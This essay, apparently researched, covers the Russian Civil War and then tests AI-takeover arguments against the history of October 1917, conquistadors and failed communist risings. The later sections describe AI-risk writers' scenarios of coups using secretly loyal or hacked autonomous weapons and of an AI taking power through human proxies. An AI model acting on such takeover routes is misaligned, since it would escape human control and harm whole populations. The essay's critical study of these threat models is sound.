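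On 6 August the Legion and troops of the rival government in Samara took Kazan, a city on the Volga where the State Bank kept much of its gold. Figes considers this the high point of the anti-Bolshevik summer and thinks it brought Moscow within striking distance. Mawdsley calls the fighting near Kazan a "skirmish" and says the attackers were still 550 miles (about 885 kilometres) from Moscow. The attackers were few, but until then the Red Army had been losing one town after another to similarly small forces. Trotsky went to the front and rallied the troops with speeches and harsh punishments, and they retook Kazan on 10 September. The Bolshevik government then reorganised its scattered units into 11 regular divisions under a central command.

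In November 1918 local Cossacks carried out a coup in Omsk, in western Siberia, and made Admiral Alexander Kolchak dictator. In March 1919 his armies attacked westwards and came within a few days' march of the Volga. The Soviet army on that front was losing men to desertion, illness and wounds faster than it could replace them. But Kolchak's advance did not set off a major uprising behind the Soviet lines, and he never built a secure government in Siberia. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, a young commander who had served in the tsar's army, broke through Kolchak's line near Samara in May, according to New Left Review's *Introduction to Tukhachevsky*. By mid-summer Kolchak's armies were back beyond the Urals.

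The next attack came from the south, where General Anton Denikin led the Volunteer Army and its Cossack allies. On 6 July 1919 the Soviet command on that front telegraphed that four of its divisions lacked 80 to 90 per cent of their men, horses and carts. But just over two weeks later, according to a telegram from Orel, so many deserters had come back that the province's reserve units were overfull, and hungry soldiers were breaking into houses to find bread.

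Figes thinks these deserters returned because they were afraid of losing their land. Peasants in Orel province had 28 per cent more land in 1919 than in 1917, mostly from private estates, and many of Denikin's officers came from landowning families. In July and August, 230,000 deserters returned in the military districts of Orel and Moscow, more than 40 per cent of the total for all Soviet territory. The explanation is persuasive, though these figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The two districts were densely populated and would have supplied many of the returning men anyway, and the June amnesty had just shown deserters that they could come back safely. But peasants on the Volga had also joined up in larger numbers after living under the Whites, or close to them, in 1918, which supports Figes's explanation.

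Denikin kept advancing and took Orel, about 400 kilometres from Moscow, in October. That month General Nikolai Yudenich advanced on Petrograd from Estonia with fewer than 20,000 men and reached the Pulkovo Heights, where Krasnov's Cossacks had lost two years earlier. The Red Army drove both back. Denikin's forces fell apart between November and January. Kolchak lost his capital in November, and the Legion later handed him over to the local authorities, who shot him in February 1920, in return for free passage east.

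The Bolsheviks probably came closest to defeat in August 1918, although the enemy was further from Moscow then than in October 1919. In 1918 the Red Army had few disciplined units, and losing another city or two might have persuaded many of them that the government was finished. By October 1919 the army had about 2.5 million men on its rolls and could survive a retreat. Losing Orel was still extremely dangerous, because the Tula arsenal was less than 200 kilometres away on the road to Moscow and the army was already short of ammunition.

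The Whites would probably have found Moscow harder to hold than to take. As Denikin advanced, he had to conscript peasants who did not want to fight for him, and Nestor Makhno's Ukrainian peasant army attacked his supply lines. A White general ruling from Moscow would have faced the same problems the Bolsheviks had faced since 1917, but without the land decree to offer the villages. The Bolsheviks could well have lost the war without any other side gaining secure control of the country.

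The fighting continued after Denikin's defeat. Poland invaded Ukraine in April 1920, and the Red Army drove the Polish troops back almost to Warsaw before losing there. In November the Red Army broke into Crimea and defeated the last large White army, under General Pyotr Wrangel. Mawdsley considers the main fighting over by then, although the last Japanese troops left the Far East only in 1922. The historian Jonathan Smele treats the period from 1916 to 1926 as a series of wars, several of which did not involve the Bolsheviks. In *The “Russian” Civil Wars, 1916–1926*, a review of Smele's book, Paletta writes that, in Smele's account, the Bolsheviks won the most important wars but not all of them. They won in Russia itself and, after a long struggle, in most of the old empire, but Poland, Finland and the Baltic states stayed independent.

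### Why the Reds won

The Reds' greatest advantage was the territory they never lost. Mawdsley points out that they always controlled the region around Petrograd and Moscow, the most developed part of Russia, while their enemies were confined to the edges of the country. A passage on Weapons and Warfare calls winning and keeping this region in 1917–18 "the decisive achievement of the Civil War". The region had the largest block of the old empire's people, most of its war industry and most of the old army's stores. The main railways met in Moscow, so the Reds could move troops between fronts by short routes.

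The White armies were separated from one another. Weapons and Warfare notes that Kolchak and Denikin never met during the war and could not have, and that an officer who tried to cross between them by the Caspian Sea was captured and executed. Each army attacked as soon as it was ready. They had good reasons not to wait, since the Red Army grew every month and the Allies would support only armies that were winning. But attacking at different times meant that Kolchak was already retreating when Denikin began his main advance.

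The Whites were politically divided too. The Volunteer Army quarrelled with the Cossacks, who wanted autonomy. Its slogan, "Russia one and indivisible", offended Ukrainians and other peoples who might have fought beside the army. The moderate socialists of the Samara government had little in common with the generals who replaced them.

Foreign intervention was limited. Mawdsley thinks that Germany and its allies intervened more significantly than the British, French, Americans or Japanese, who in 1918 occupied only remote ports. The Allies had mainly wanted to keep Russia in the war against Germany, and they lost that motive when the war ended in November 1918. France landed a considerable force at Odessa in December but gave up the city the following April. Britain sent Denikin equipment and supplies but no army. This help kept the Whites fighting longer, but no outside power seriously tried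 to take Moscow. The presence of foreigners also let the Bolsheviks present themselves as Russia's defenders.

Figes argues that the peasants decided the war. Neither side had much authority in the countryside, and most villages disliked both, but they feared the return of the landlords more than they feared Bolshevik grain collectors. That fear brought enough men back to the Red Army at the critical moments, when the Whites approached. It does not fully explain the Red victory, because the men also needed rifles and trains. The Reds had far more of both because they held the heartland, which gave them the means to raise a large army.

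The seizure of Petrograd in October 1917 gave the Bolsheviks only some of their advantages in the civil war. They gained the city's factories, the central ministries and the right to issue decrees in the government's name. They took Moscow, the centre of the railway network, in a separate week of fighting, and local soviets and travelling detachments secured most of the other towns over the winter, along with their arsenals and army stores. Holding the centre also kept the White armies apart, although it did not cause their political quarrels. The Allies were weary of war for reasons unrelated to the seizure.

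The land decree gave peasants a reason to prefer the new government to the Whites, but it did not bring them into the army. In the summer of 1918, when the Bolsheviks already held the capital and the railways, only one in seven of the men called up in the districts near the front reported. The October seizure had put the Bolsheviks in a much better position than any of their rivals to build an army, but the registers, officers, rural committees and amnesties they used to build it all came later.

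### Comparing 1920 with October

The Red Army had five million soldiers in late 1920, while Trotsky estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 people took part in the seizure of Petrograd. On its face, holding Russia took 167 to 200 times as many people as seizing its capital.

This greatly overstates the gap, because it compares everyone enrolled in the army in 1920 with only those who acted in 1917. The 500,000 to 700,000 fighters of October 1920 are a better match for Trotsky's figure, and are roughly 17 to 28 times as numerous. Comparing total strength in both years gives a similar result. The garrison, Red Guards and sailors in Petrograd numbered about 180,000 on the earlier estimates, and the army's five million in 1920 was about 28 times that.

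An army of five million was also larger than the war required. The army reached that size after beating Kolchak and Denikin, during the wars with Poland and Wrangel, and many of its men were untrained. In December 1919 a member of the Western Front's military council told Lenin that a million well-fed, well-clothed men would be far more useful than three million hungry, half-naked ones. Figes agrees that the army could have been smaller by 1920, though he thinks the Bolsheviks had no real alternative to mass conscription in the autumn of 1918, when they expected a large foreign invasion. The 383,000 fighters of spring 1919 were only 13 to 15 times the number who took part in the October 1917 seizure of power.

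The gap in fighting strength between October and the civil war disappears relative to population. Trotsky's 30,000 were about 1.1 per cent of Petrograd's population, while 700,000 fighters were about 0.4 per cent of the whole country's, which Figes estimates at 160 million. Much of the difference in numbers comes from comparing a city with a country.

Accounting for time, however, widens the gap between the seizure of Petrograd and the civil war. Trotsky's estimate covers 24 hours, so it represents at most 30,000 days of service. If 383,000 fighters served for just one year, they would give about 140 million days, more than 4,000 times as many. Even by the narrower definition, the war lasted about three years. The state also had to feed the fighters every day, along with the millions of soldiers who were not fighting.

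## Governing by force: grain, terror, revolt and the total cost

The Red Army lived on grain from villages that mostly did not want to give it up. The Bolsheviks still had this problem after they beat the Whites under Kolchak and Denikin. They faced their largest revolts then, from people they already governed.

### Why the government needed the people it ruled

Petrograd and Moscow could not feed themselves. In 1913 Ukraine had grown about two-fifths of the grain harvest and three-fifths of the grain that farming regions sold to industrial regions and abroad (Harrison and Markevich 2012, *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*). The Germans occupied Ukraine in the spring of 1918, so the Bolsheviks had to find grain in the regions they still held.

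Peasants in those regions had little reason to sell. Before the war they had sold grain to buy factory goods such as cloth and tools. During the war factories switched to making shells and uniforms, so there was little for peasants to buy, and inflation soon wiped out the value of any money they saved. By July 1921 prices were about 80,000 times their 1913 level. The government had little else to offer, because tax revenue had collapsed and nobody would lend to it. It could print more money or take the grain by force.

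Hunger then drove workers out of the cities and back to their villages, which left the factories and railways short of labour and the peasants with even fewer goods to buy. The army took men and horses from the same villages that had to bring in the harvest. Food shortages had helped bring down both the tsar and the Provisional Government, so the Bolsheviks had good reason to fear hungry cities. Every step in this process depends on human labour, which an AI might or might not need.

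### Taking the grain

The Bolsheviks inherited the idea of compulsory grain deliveries. The tsar's ministers had imposed regional quotas in November 1916, and the Provisional Government had declared a state monopoly on grain in March 1917. Neither government could enforce its rules. The Bolsheviks used the same approach with far more violence.

In May 1918 the Bolsheviks set up a Food Army to seize grain, with help from committees of poor peasants in the villages. Under a June order (Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, *Food Requisition Detachments*, 1918), soviets and trade unions were to form detachments of workers and peasants from starving provinces. The detachments were to harvest the former landlords' estates and the land of "kulaks", their name for richer peasants, and move any surplus to state stores. In August, food commissar Tsiurupa's *Instructions for Requisitioning Grain* (1918)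 put each requisition detachment under both a military commander and a political commissar, much like a Red Army unit.

Svidersky (1920), in *The Food Policy of the Soviet Government*, counts 400 food detachments with 13,000 men in the campaign of 1918–19, or about 33 men in each. Nearly 13,000 more workers joined for the next campaign, which agrees with the figure of 26,000 people that 1914-1918-Online's *Post-war Societies (Russian Empire)* (2014) gives for mid-1919. Trotsky estimated that about as many people took part in the seizure of Petrograd. The seizure took a day or two, but the food detachments had to return to the villages after every harvest, and they relied on the separate Food Army when peasants refused to deliver.

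The Food Army met only 10 per cent of its targets in its first campaign, according to 1914-1918-Online, and the government abandoned the committees of poor peasants in most of the country at the end of 1918. In January 1919 it turned to planned quotas, known as *prodrazverstka* (roughly "food allocation"). Officials estimated a region's harvest, subtracted what peasants needed for food and seed, and declared the rest a surplus, which the region had to sell to the state at a low fixed price. Each village was collectively responsible for delivering its share.

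The weakest step was the estimate, because officials consistently thought the villages had more grain than they did. When a village missed its quota, they assumed it was hiding grain and sent men to search. A village whose real surplus was smaller than its quota could deliver the full amount only by giving up grain it needed for food or seed.

The system spread as the Red Army advanced. It first covered grain and fodder in part of central Russia. By 1919–20 it also covered potatoes and meat, and had reached Ukraine, Siberia and Turkestan, according to the Presidential Library's *The Council of the People’s Commissars Decree on Prodrazverstka issued*. According to Soviet statistics, the state collected about 1.8 million tonnes of grain in 1918–19, 3.5 million in 1919–20 and 6 million in 1920–21. Much of the increase came from newly conquered territory, so it does not show that the detachments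 had become much more effective. In Ukraine, the state took 2.6 million tonnes from a harvest of about 8.6 million in 1920–21, or 30 per cent, according to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine.

Lenin later admitted that the government had taken grain "mostly" on credit, in exchange for nearly worthless money. Peasants responded by hiding grain, selling it on the black market and sowing less. Lars Lih, a historian of the food supply, points out that even without quotas they had no reason to grow a surplus while there was nothing to buy. So the quotas were not the only cause, but they made matters worse, because a peasant with spare grain could barter it with hungry townspeople only if officials did not find it first.

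Requisitioning fed the army well enough for it to win, but it never fed the cities properly. In the spring of 1919 the average worker in Petrograd ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day, about half the pre-war level. Each year's collections also gave peasants another reason to plant less the following year.

### The Cheka and the Red Terror

The Cheka, the political police founded in December 1917, began with a few dozen staff. According to general accounts, it had about 40,000 by the end of 1918 and roughly a quarter of a million in 1921, including its own troops. Besides hunting conspirators, it broke strikes, policed private trade and helped to collect grain.

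On 30 August 1918 an assassin killed the head of the Petrograd Cheka, and someone shot and badly wounded Lenin in Moscow the same day. Lenin's cabinet adopted a decree "On the Red Terror" on 5 September. According to Presidential Library's *Individual and Mass Terror during the Civil War*, the decree allowed the authorities to shoot anyone connected with White organisations, conspiracies or revolts, and justified this as protecting the rear.

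The Cheka targeted many people besides armed opponents. Martyn Latsis, one of its leaders, told his colleagues not to look for evidence that a suspect had acted against the Soviet government. "We are exterminating the bourgeoisie as a class," he said, as quoted by National Geographic. The Cheka executed at least 10,000 people within months and sent thousands more to camps.

Estimates of the total dead vary enormously. Latsis published a count of just under 13,000 executions for 1918–20, which is almost certainly too low because local branches often killed people without reporting it. Historians' estimates commonly range from 50,000 to 200,000. National Geographic mentions accounts as high as 1.3 million, which is hard to accept unless it includes people who died when troops put down revolts.

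Historians also disagree about why the Bolsheviks used so much terror. Some think they were carrying out a Marxist programme of class war, others that they were doing what the war demanded in order to survive. *Violence to Velvet* takes the second view, arguing that the Bolsheviks did not start mass terror and that foreign military intervention was the catalyst for it. This view gets some support from the White armies, which were about as violent as the Red Army, according to 1914-1918-Online. The Whites were not Marxists, so Bolshevik ideology cannot explain all the brutality of the war.

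The dispute extends to economic policy. Historians call the combination of requisitioning, state-owned industry and rationing *war communism*. In 1921 Lenin said that "extreme want, ruin and war" had forced it on his government. Harrison and Markevich reject this explanation as self-serving. They cite work by Christopher Read showing that in the spring of 1918 Lenin believed the civil war was already over, yet still wanted to suppress economic resistance and impose "iron discipline". The government also tightened its policies in 1920, after beating the main White armies. That November it extended state ownership to workshops with only one or two workers.

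The timing is good evidence that war alone did not produce these policies. It is weaker evidence that ideology did, because the cities were already hungry in the spring of 1918 and any government would have had to find grain. The economic historian Alec Nove proposed a compromise, that the emergency strengthened the Bolsheviks who already held the most extreme views. This seems right for the terror too. War and assassination attempts help explain why mass executions began in September 1918, but not why the Cheka selected people by class. Foreign intervention was also mostly over when the government turned its full force on the peasants in 1920 and 1921.

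### Tambov

Fear of the Whites had discouraged peasants from revolting against the Bolsheviks. According to 1914-1918-Online, there were fewer peasant uprisings behind the Red lines when Denikin threatened Moscow in October 1919. Once he had lost, peasants no longer had to worry that a revolt would bring back the landlords, and by the winter of 1920–21 they were rebelling along the Volga and in Ukraine, western Siberia and the province of Tambov, south-east of Moscow.

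Historians estimate that two to three million people rebelled during the war, and the Cheka arrested about 500,000 of them. These estimates presumably include anyone who joined a local rising at some point, so the rebels were never a single force of that size. Most fought close to home and had little contact with rebels elsewhere, which let the Red Army fight them one region at a time.

The Tambov revolt began in August 1920 at Kamenka, a village 75 kilometres south of the provincial capital. Peasants ambushed a grain detachment as it left and wiped it out, then beat several punitive detachments, according to *Peasant Wars in Tambov Province*. Aleksandr Antonov, a former Socialist Revolutionary who had committed robberies for the party before the war, became the revolt's leader. His followers demanded an end to Soviet rule and a return to the freedoms of 1917. By November they had an organised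 Partisan Army and controlled the south-eastern third of the province through a network of village unions, which found recruits and supplies. *The Antonov Rebellion* (1921), an émigré newspaper report reproduced by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes commissars disappearing from the villages and peasants tearing up railway tracks.

Tukhachevsky, who had broken Kolchak's line in 1919, took command in Tambov in the spring of 1921. According to 1914-1918-Online, there were 30,000 rebels and, by the end, 130,000 government troops, more than four times the number of people who took part in the seizure of Petrograd. Both numbers are uncertain. Other estimates of the rebels range from about 20,000 to 70,000, and *Tambov Rebellion* lists nearly 30,000 government troops. Most accounts agree that the government had to send a large army to recover part of one province.

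Tukhachevsky decided that surrounding the fighters would not be enough while the population supported them, so he occupied the villages and used mobile units to chase the rebels. The authorities took hostages and interned perhaps 50,000 civilians. On 12 June 1921 Tukhachevsky and the senior political official in the province ordered the army to use poison gas to clear the forests where rebels were hiding. It is less clear how often the troops carried out this order.

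By July the army had largely won, although Antonov survived until 1922. Concessions contributed to this as well as force. The authorities had stopped requisitioning grain in the province by February, and they also distributed land and seed and let rebels surrender in return for an oath. Many peasants accepted these terms, partly to get rid of the occupying troops, who were another 130,000 people to feed.

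### Kronstadt

The revolt at the island naval base of Kronstadt was smaller but more embarrassing for the Bolsheviks, because sailors from the base had marched in the July Days and helped take the Winter Palace. In February 1921 strikes broke out in Petrograd after the authorities cut the bread ration, and the sailors sent delegates to investigate. On 1 March a mass meeting at the base demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, free speech for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners. The sailors also wanted equal rations and the removal of the armed detachments that stopped people from bringing food into the cities.

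These were largely the promises of 1917. Soviet leaders claimed that peasant recruits had replaced the revolutionary sailors of that year. The historian Israel Getzler checked the records of the two battleships where the revolt began and found that more than nine in ten of the sailors with a known enlistment date had joined the navy by 1917. Many also had families in villages suffering from requisitioning.

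According to general accounts, there were about 15,000 rebels. The first assault on the base failed, and some soldiers refused to advance across the ice of the Gulf of Finland. The government then assembled roughly 50,000 men, who took the base on 17 and 18 March. About 8,000 people escaped over the ice to Finland. The authorities executed hundreds of prisoners afterwards. Estimates of the dead vary widely.

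In October 1917 Kerensky could not find enough men to save his government. By 1921 the Bolsheviks had spent three years building an army and a police force, and they no longer depended on soldiers choosing to follow the Soviet. That year they got tens of thousands of men to cross open ice under fire and attack sailors who were demanding free elections to the soviets.

### A concession after victory

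On 15 March, while the sailors still held Kronstadt, the Bolshevik party congress voted to replace requisitioning with a tax in kind. The tax was lower than the old quotas. Peasants knew in advance how much they owed and could sell the rest of their harvest. The government also allowed small private businesses and largely gave up its labour armies. These changes became known as the New Economic Policy, or NEP.

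The peasant revolts and the collapse of the food supply had persuaded Lenin to make the change before the Kronstadt sailors rose. He had drafted a proposal for a grain tax on 8 February. The sailors' revolt probably made it easier to win over a reluctant party. 1914-1918-Online describes the risings and strikes as a kind of "collective bargaining by riot", in which people forced concessions from a government whose basic values they partly shared.

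The timing may also reflect the end of the war, since the same account notes that the government could relax its policies only once it had beaten the Whites and foreign intervention was ending. But the Bolsheviks were already much safer in the autumn of 1920, and they responded by making their policies harsher. The threat from the Whites may have delayed the concession, but the government made it only under pressure from revolt and hunger.

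The rebels lost every important battle but still forced the Bolsheviks to end requisitioning, because the Red Army could not make peasants plant grain that the state intended to take. In Tambov, the Bolsheviks gave way on grain while they were still hunting the rebels who had demanded the change. The concession was purely economic. The congress that ended requisitioning also banned organised factions inside the party, and by then most members of the other socialist parties were in prison or abroad.

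### The collapse of the economy

*Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) reconstructs Russia's national income for these years from production records. The table covers the territory that later became the Soviet Union and compares each year with 1913, using 1913 prices.

| Year | National income | Income per head | Farm output | Large-scale industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
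| 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1917 | 82 | 77 | 80 | 73 |
| 1918 | 50 | 47 | 61 | 31 |
| 1919 | 43 | 41 | 53 | 17 |
| 1920 | 42 | 41 | 50 | 17 |
| 1921 | 38 | 37 | 45 | 16 |
| 1922 | 44 | 43 | 54 | 22 |

By 1917, national income had fallen by 18 per cent, slightly less than the average for other continental countries in the war. It fell by more than half in the next four years. About 71 per cent of the total fall between 1913 and 1921 came after the end of 1917. The comparison between the two periods isn't perfect, because the World War had already damaged the food market and the railways when the Bolsheviks took over.

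The economy shrank fastest in 1918, before the biggest battles between the Red and White armies. Markevich and Harrison conclude that the Bolsheviks' confiscations and rule by decree probably did more damage than the fighting. Farm statistics support this, since peasants cut their sowing by 12 per cent between 1917 and 1919 even in provinces without fighting, compared with a fifth in provinces with it.

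This argument is plausible, but the 1918 figures overstate the case. The two economists count soldiers' service as national income, and it almost disappeared when the old army went home, which accounts for about a fifth of the year's fall. Munitions factories also lost their customer, and the loss of Ukraine cut northern industry off from coal. The records for 1918 are also the worst of the period. The failure to recover in 1920 is better evidence against the policies, since there was much less fighting by then.

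The Bolsheviks won, but they ended up governing a country with less than two-fifths of its pre-war income. Recovery began only in 1922, under the NEP, and national income did not return to its 1913 level until 1926–27. By comparison, output in the American Confederacy, which lost its civil war, fell by about half during the fighting.

### The dead

Markevich and Harrison estimate that 13 million more people died between 1914 and 1923 than would have died in peacetime, equal to nearly a tenth of the pre-war population. Only 1.6 million were soldiers who died in the First World War. The other 11.4 million include victims of fighting, terror, disease and famine, but Markevich and Harrison do not divide them by cause.

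The table gives separate estimates for the main causes. The rows overlap (many soldiers and famine victims died of typhus, for example), so they do not add up to a total.

| Cause | Estimated deaths | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 1.6 million soldiers on later Soviet territory; 2 million Russians in all | Markevich and Harrison; *Violence to Velvet* |
| Red Army deaths, about two-thirds from disease | Just under 1 million | Russian military records |
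| Cheka executions | 50,000–200,000; extremes of 13,000 and 1.3 million | Historians' estimates; Latsis; National Geographic |
| Typhus | 2–3 million | General accounts |
| Famine of 1921–22, with related disease | About 2 million to more than 5 million | 1914-1918-Online; Harrison and Markevich |

Subtracting the famine from the 11.4 million leaves roughly six to nine million deaths, most from the civil war and its epidemics. The remainder also includes civilians who died during the First World War, so this calculation is only rough. The figure of 10.5 million civil war dead in *Violence to Velvet* therefore probably includes the famine, and certainly covers far more than battle deaths.

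1914-1918-Online gives a much lower estimate of 3.5 to 4.5 million losses from the civil war and famine in Russia and Ukraine together. But according to the same account, the population fell by ten million between 1917 and 1922, and at most 2.5 million people emigrated. That leaves at least three million people unaccounted for, though a lower birth rate could explain some of the gap. The higher total seems more reliable, even though Markevich and Harrison had to interpolate the population for 1919.

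The famine was partly a natural disaster. Drought struck the Volga and other grain regions in 1921, after two very poor harvests. But peasants had been sowing less for years, and requisitioning had taken reserves that might have fed villages through a bad season. Nobody has established how many people would still have died without the war or the quotas.

### Who paid

Civilians made up most of the dead, and hunger killed more people than fighting or terror. Peasants on the Volga and in Ukraine suffered the worst of the famine. About 150,000 Jews, mainly in Ukraine, were murdered, assaulted or extorted in the pogroms of 1918–20. White and Ukrainian troops carried out many of the attacks, and some Red Army units also took part. The Bolsheviks deported or killed large numbers of Cossacks on the Don. Between 800,000 and four million children lost their parents or homes.

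The workers in whose name the Bolsheviks governed also suffered heavily. By the end of the war, their money wages bought about 4 per cent of what they had bought before it, and they survived on rations, barter and whatever they could take from the factory. General accounts put Petrograd's population at a little over 700,000 in 1920, down from well over two million in 1917. Some of the missing people had died or joined the army, but most had probably left to look for food. The Bolshevik leaders did not go hungry on this scale, and they stayed in power despite the country's losses.

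## The argument that seizure is easy

Some writers on AI think that a takeover would need very little force. They argue mostly from coups and conquests in general, and none of them has worked the argument through for Petrograd. Reconstructed from what they say about other cases, it would go like this:

1. In October 1917 a small force took the capital of a great state.
2. It succeeded through coordination, good timing and the inaction of most of the garrison, and its numbers mattered much less.
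3. Advanced AI could coordinate better than the Bolsheviks, choose its moment better and keep more of the defenders inactive.
4. An AI, or a few people using one, could therefore seize a state with very little force.

The conclusion concerns only seizure. Someone could accept all of it and still expect the new rulers to lose power within a month.

### Battalions and robots

Forethought comes closest to making this argument, although it writes about coups by people who use AI. It suggests that controlling a fraction of a country's armed forces might be enough, because coups have succeeded with "just a few battalions" that could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred to a thousand soldiers, so a few battalions might be 2,000 or 3,000 people. That is about a tenth of Trotsky's estimate for October, but may be close to the number who took the key buildings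 overnight.

The claim is true, but it depends heavily on the condition about other forces. Two coup attempts in Chile in 1973 show why. On 29 June an armoured regiment surrounded the presidential palace in Santiago, but the attempt collapsed within hours because the army's commander, Carlos Prats, brought out other units against it. On 11 September the heads of the armed forces led a coup and overthrew President Salvador Allende in a day.

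Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses Chile's September 1973 coup as the historical precedent for a sudden AI takeover. The plotters prepared in secret and quickly ended 46 years of democratic rule. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but thinks an AI might one day organise something similar by coordinating people remotely. The coup is good evidence that an old democracy can fall fast, but not that a small force is enough to overthrow one. The September plotters commanded the army, navy, air force and national police, and a regiment that had acted alone in June was defeated.

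AI could change which forces are able to intervene. Forethought describes four ways to gain military power without soldiers. A state might deploy autonomous weapons that obey one person even when the orders are illegal, the weapons' developer might make them secretly loyal to someone, or an attacker might hack them. The fourth way, in which a group secretly builds its own weapons, is the only one that does not require the state to automate its army first. A hacker would not have to control every weapon, because disabling some of them would help the attacker as the neutral regiments helped the Bolsheviks.

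Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, illustrates this with numbers in his interview with AXRP. He supposes that 10 per cent of a country's AI systems are secretly loyal to a plotter and that the other 90 per cent default to inaction in a chaotic constitutional crisis. The 10 per cent would be enough, he says, because nothing would block them. That follows from his assumptions, but the two sides would be equal if only one in nine of the inactive systems defended the government. In Petrograd, by the rough estimates given earlier, the government needed about one in six of the inactive soldiers to match the Bolsheviks.

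The bigger difference is how the defenders become inactive. Petrograd's soldiers decided for themselves after weeks of meetings, whereas engineers and officials would decide for robots, perhaps years before any crisis and for thousands of them at once. Some careful design choices could even help a plotter. Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens and that the human army should deal with any human insurrection. This rule would prevent a president from using robots against protesters, but it would also stop the robots from defending the parliament against human plotters. An AI that attacked with machines would benefit less, because the robots could still fight other AI systems.

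### The conquistadors and Lenin

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, discusses the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered an empire of several million people in just over two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers.

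Kokotajlo, who writes about forecasting AI and says he is not a historian, thinks the conquerors' technology was better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly better. He argues that 500 trained local warriors with Cortés's guns and armour could not have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience of earlier conquests. He concludes that a small force with modest advantages can occasionally conquer large parts of the world, and that takeover by a small AI is therefore less implausible than people often think.

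Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox was spreading through Mexico before the final attack on the Aztec capital, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might apply only in "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Afonso's conquests partly support his decision, because neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese, but Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires. Both empires that did fall to a small force were already in serious trouble, so Kokotajlo should probably have kept the caveat, which also fits Petrograd.

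A LessWrong post makes the only argument of this kind that uses Lenin himself. Its author was answering a friend who believed in something like an efficient market for power, in which societies, unlike software, notice an attack and push back. The author replied that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon had all taken over nations anyway, and that a superintelligent AI could do whatever they did, working through several human proxies in case some failed.

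The post uses Lenin only as proof that such a seizure is possible, and he is a good example for that purpose. This is a much weaker claim than saying that seizure is easy. To judge how easy it is, we also need to know how many attempts failed.

### The people behind the small force

The first premise, that a small force took a great state, is accurate about Russia's size but misleading about its government, which had little authority left by October. Trotsky's estimate of the number of attackers is tiny compared with Russia's population, but about three times the number of men the government was counting on in the capital.

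The attackers also belonged to a mass movement. According to general accounts, the Bolsheviks won about 45 per cent of Petrograd's vote for the Constituent Assembly, nearly twice their national share. The vote came after the seizure, so some of these voters may just have backed the winning side, but the party had won over the Petrograd and Moscow soviets before it took power.

The conquistadors' small numbers are misleading in the same way. By Kokotajlo's figures in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, an edited talk, Cortés made his final attack on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, many of whom wanted to be free of Aztec rule. The Spanish were at most about 1 per cent of the force. Kokotajlo accepts this, and his explanation accounts for it. He describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to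 obey. The conqueror offers them a leader they can expect others to follow too, and each victory brings more allies for the next fight, so a group that starts small has a large force by the time it finishes.

This is a better model of October than the story of a few thousand Red Guards, because the Military Revolutionary Committee also gained its forces by persuasion and presented the Soviet as an authority that everyone could expect others to follow. But under this model, the AI argument depends on whether an AI could win a following. The committee was helped by a hated war, the promise of land, and eight months of elections and meetings.

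An AI with autonomous weapons might not need followers at all, but October would then be little evidence that it could seize power easily, because the Bolsheviks relied on the garrison's refusal to oppose them. An AI that relied on machines would need enough of them to defeat whoever did oppose it, and the events in Petrograd don't indicate how many that would be.

### Risings that failed

People remember the October Revolution because it succeeded. Communists tried to take other cities in the years that followed, and three of their failed attempts are useful comparisons because the communists could draw on Petrograd's example. The numbers below are approximate and come from general accounts.

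In Berlin in January 1919, the government dismissed a popular left-wing police chief, and on 5 January more than 100,000 people marched in protest. Armed men occupied the offices of several newspapers, and a revolutionary committee of about 50 people announced that it would overthrow the government. Even larger crowds gathered the next day, but the committee spent it in discussion and gave them nothing to do. A division of revolutionary sailors, whose help the committee had expected, declared itself neutral. The government then brought in loyal troops and the Freikorps, volunteer units led mostly by former officers, and retook the buildings by 12 January. Between 150 and 200 people died in the fighting. Three days later, officers had two communist leaders, Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht, murdered.

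Four years later the German Communist Party, with Moscow's help, planned a national rising that became known as the "German October". Its leaders cancelled the plan on 21 October 1923 after left-wing Social Democrats refused to support a general strike. Communists in Hamburg went ahead two days later, possibly because they had not heard that it was cancelled. They raided police stations for weapons before dawn and captured 17 of the stations. About 1,300 people fought, roughly a tenth of the party's members in the area. Hardly anyone rose elsewhere in Germany, and the police had largely regained control by the end of the next day. About 100 people died, more than half of them bystanders.

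The rising in Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, on 1 December 1924 involved the fewest people and the most careful planning. At dawn, about 280 armed communists, some of whom had come secretly from the Soviet Union, attacked barracks, railway stations, government buildings and communications. They surprised the government and briefly held several of their targets. But the soldiers they hoped to win over stayed loyal, and the rising ended in about five hours. More than 20 people died on the government's side, and the rebels lost far more, including those the government executed afterwards.

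| Rising | Rebels | Soldiers and police nearby | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd, 1917 | 25,000–30,000 at most | Mostly inactive; the government counted on 10,000 | Government fell in about two days |
| Berlin, 1919 | Crowds of 100,000 or more, far fewer of them armed | Many neutral; loyal troops and Freikorps attacked | Defeated in about a week |
| Hamburg, 1923 | About 1,300 | Police fought back | Defeated in about two days |
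| Tallinn, 1924 | About 280 | Army stayed loyal | Defeated in about five hours |

Berlin is the most interesting of the three because it had some of the conditions that helped the Bolsheviks. Germany had lost the war and its emperor had abdicated two months earlier, the crowds were enormous, and many of the capital's troops stayed neutral. Their neutrality helped the government because it had troops nearby who would fight for it, and the rebels were relying on a crowd that had no orders.

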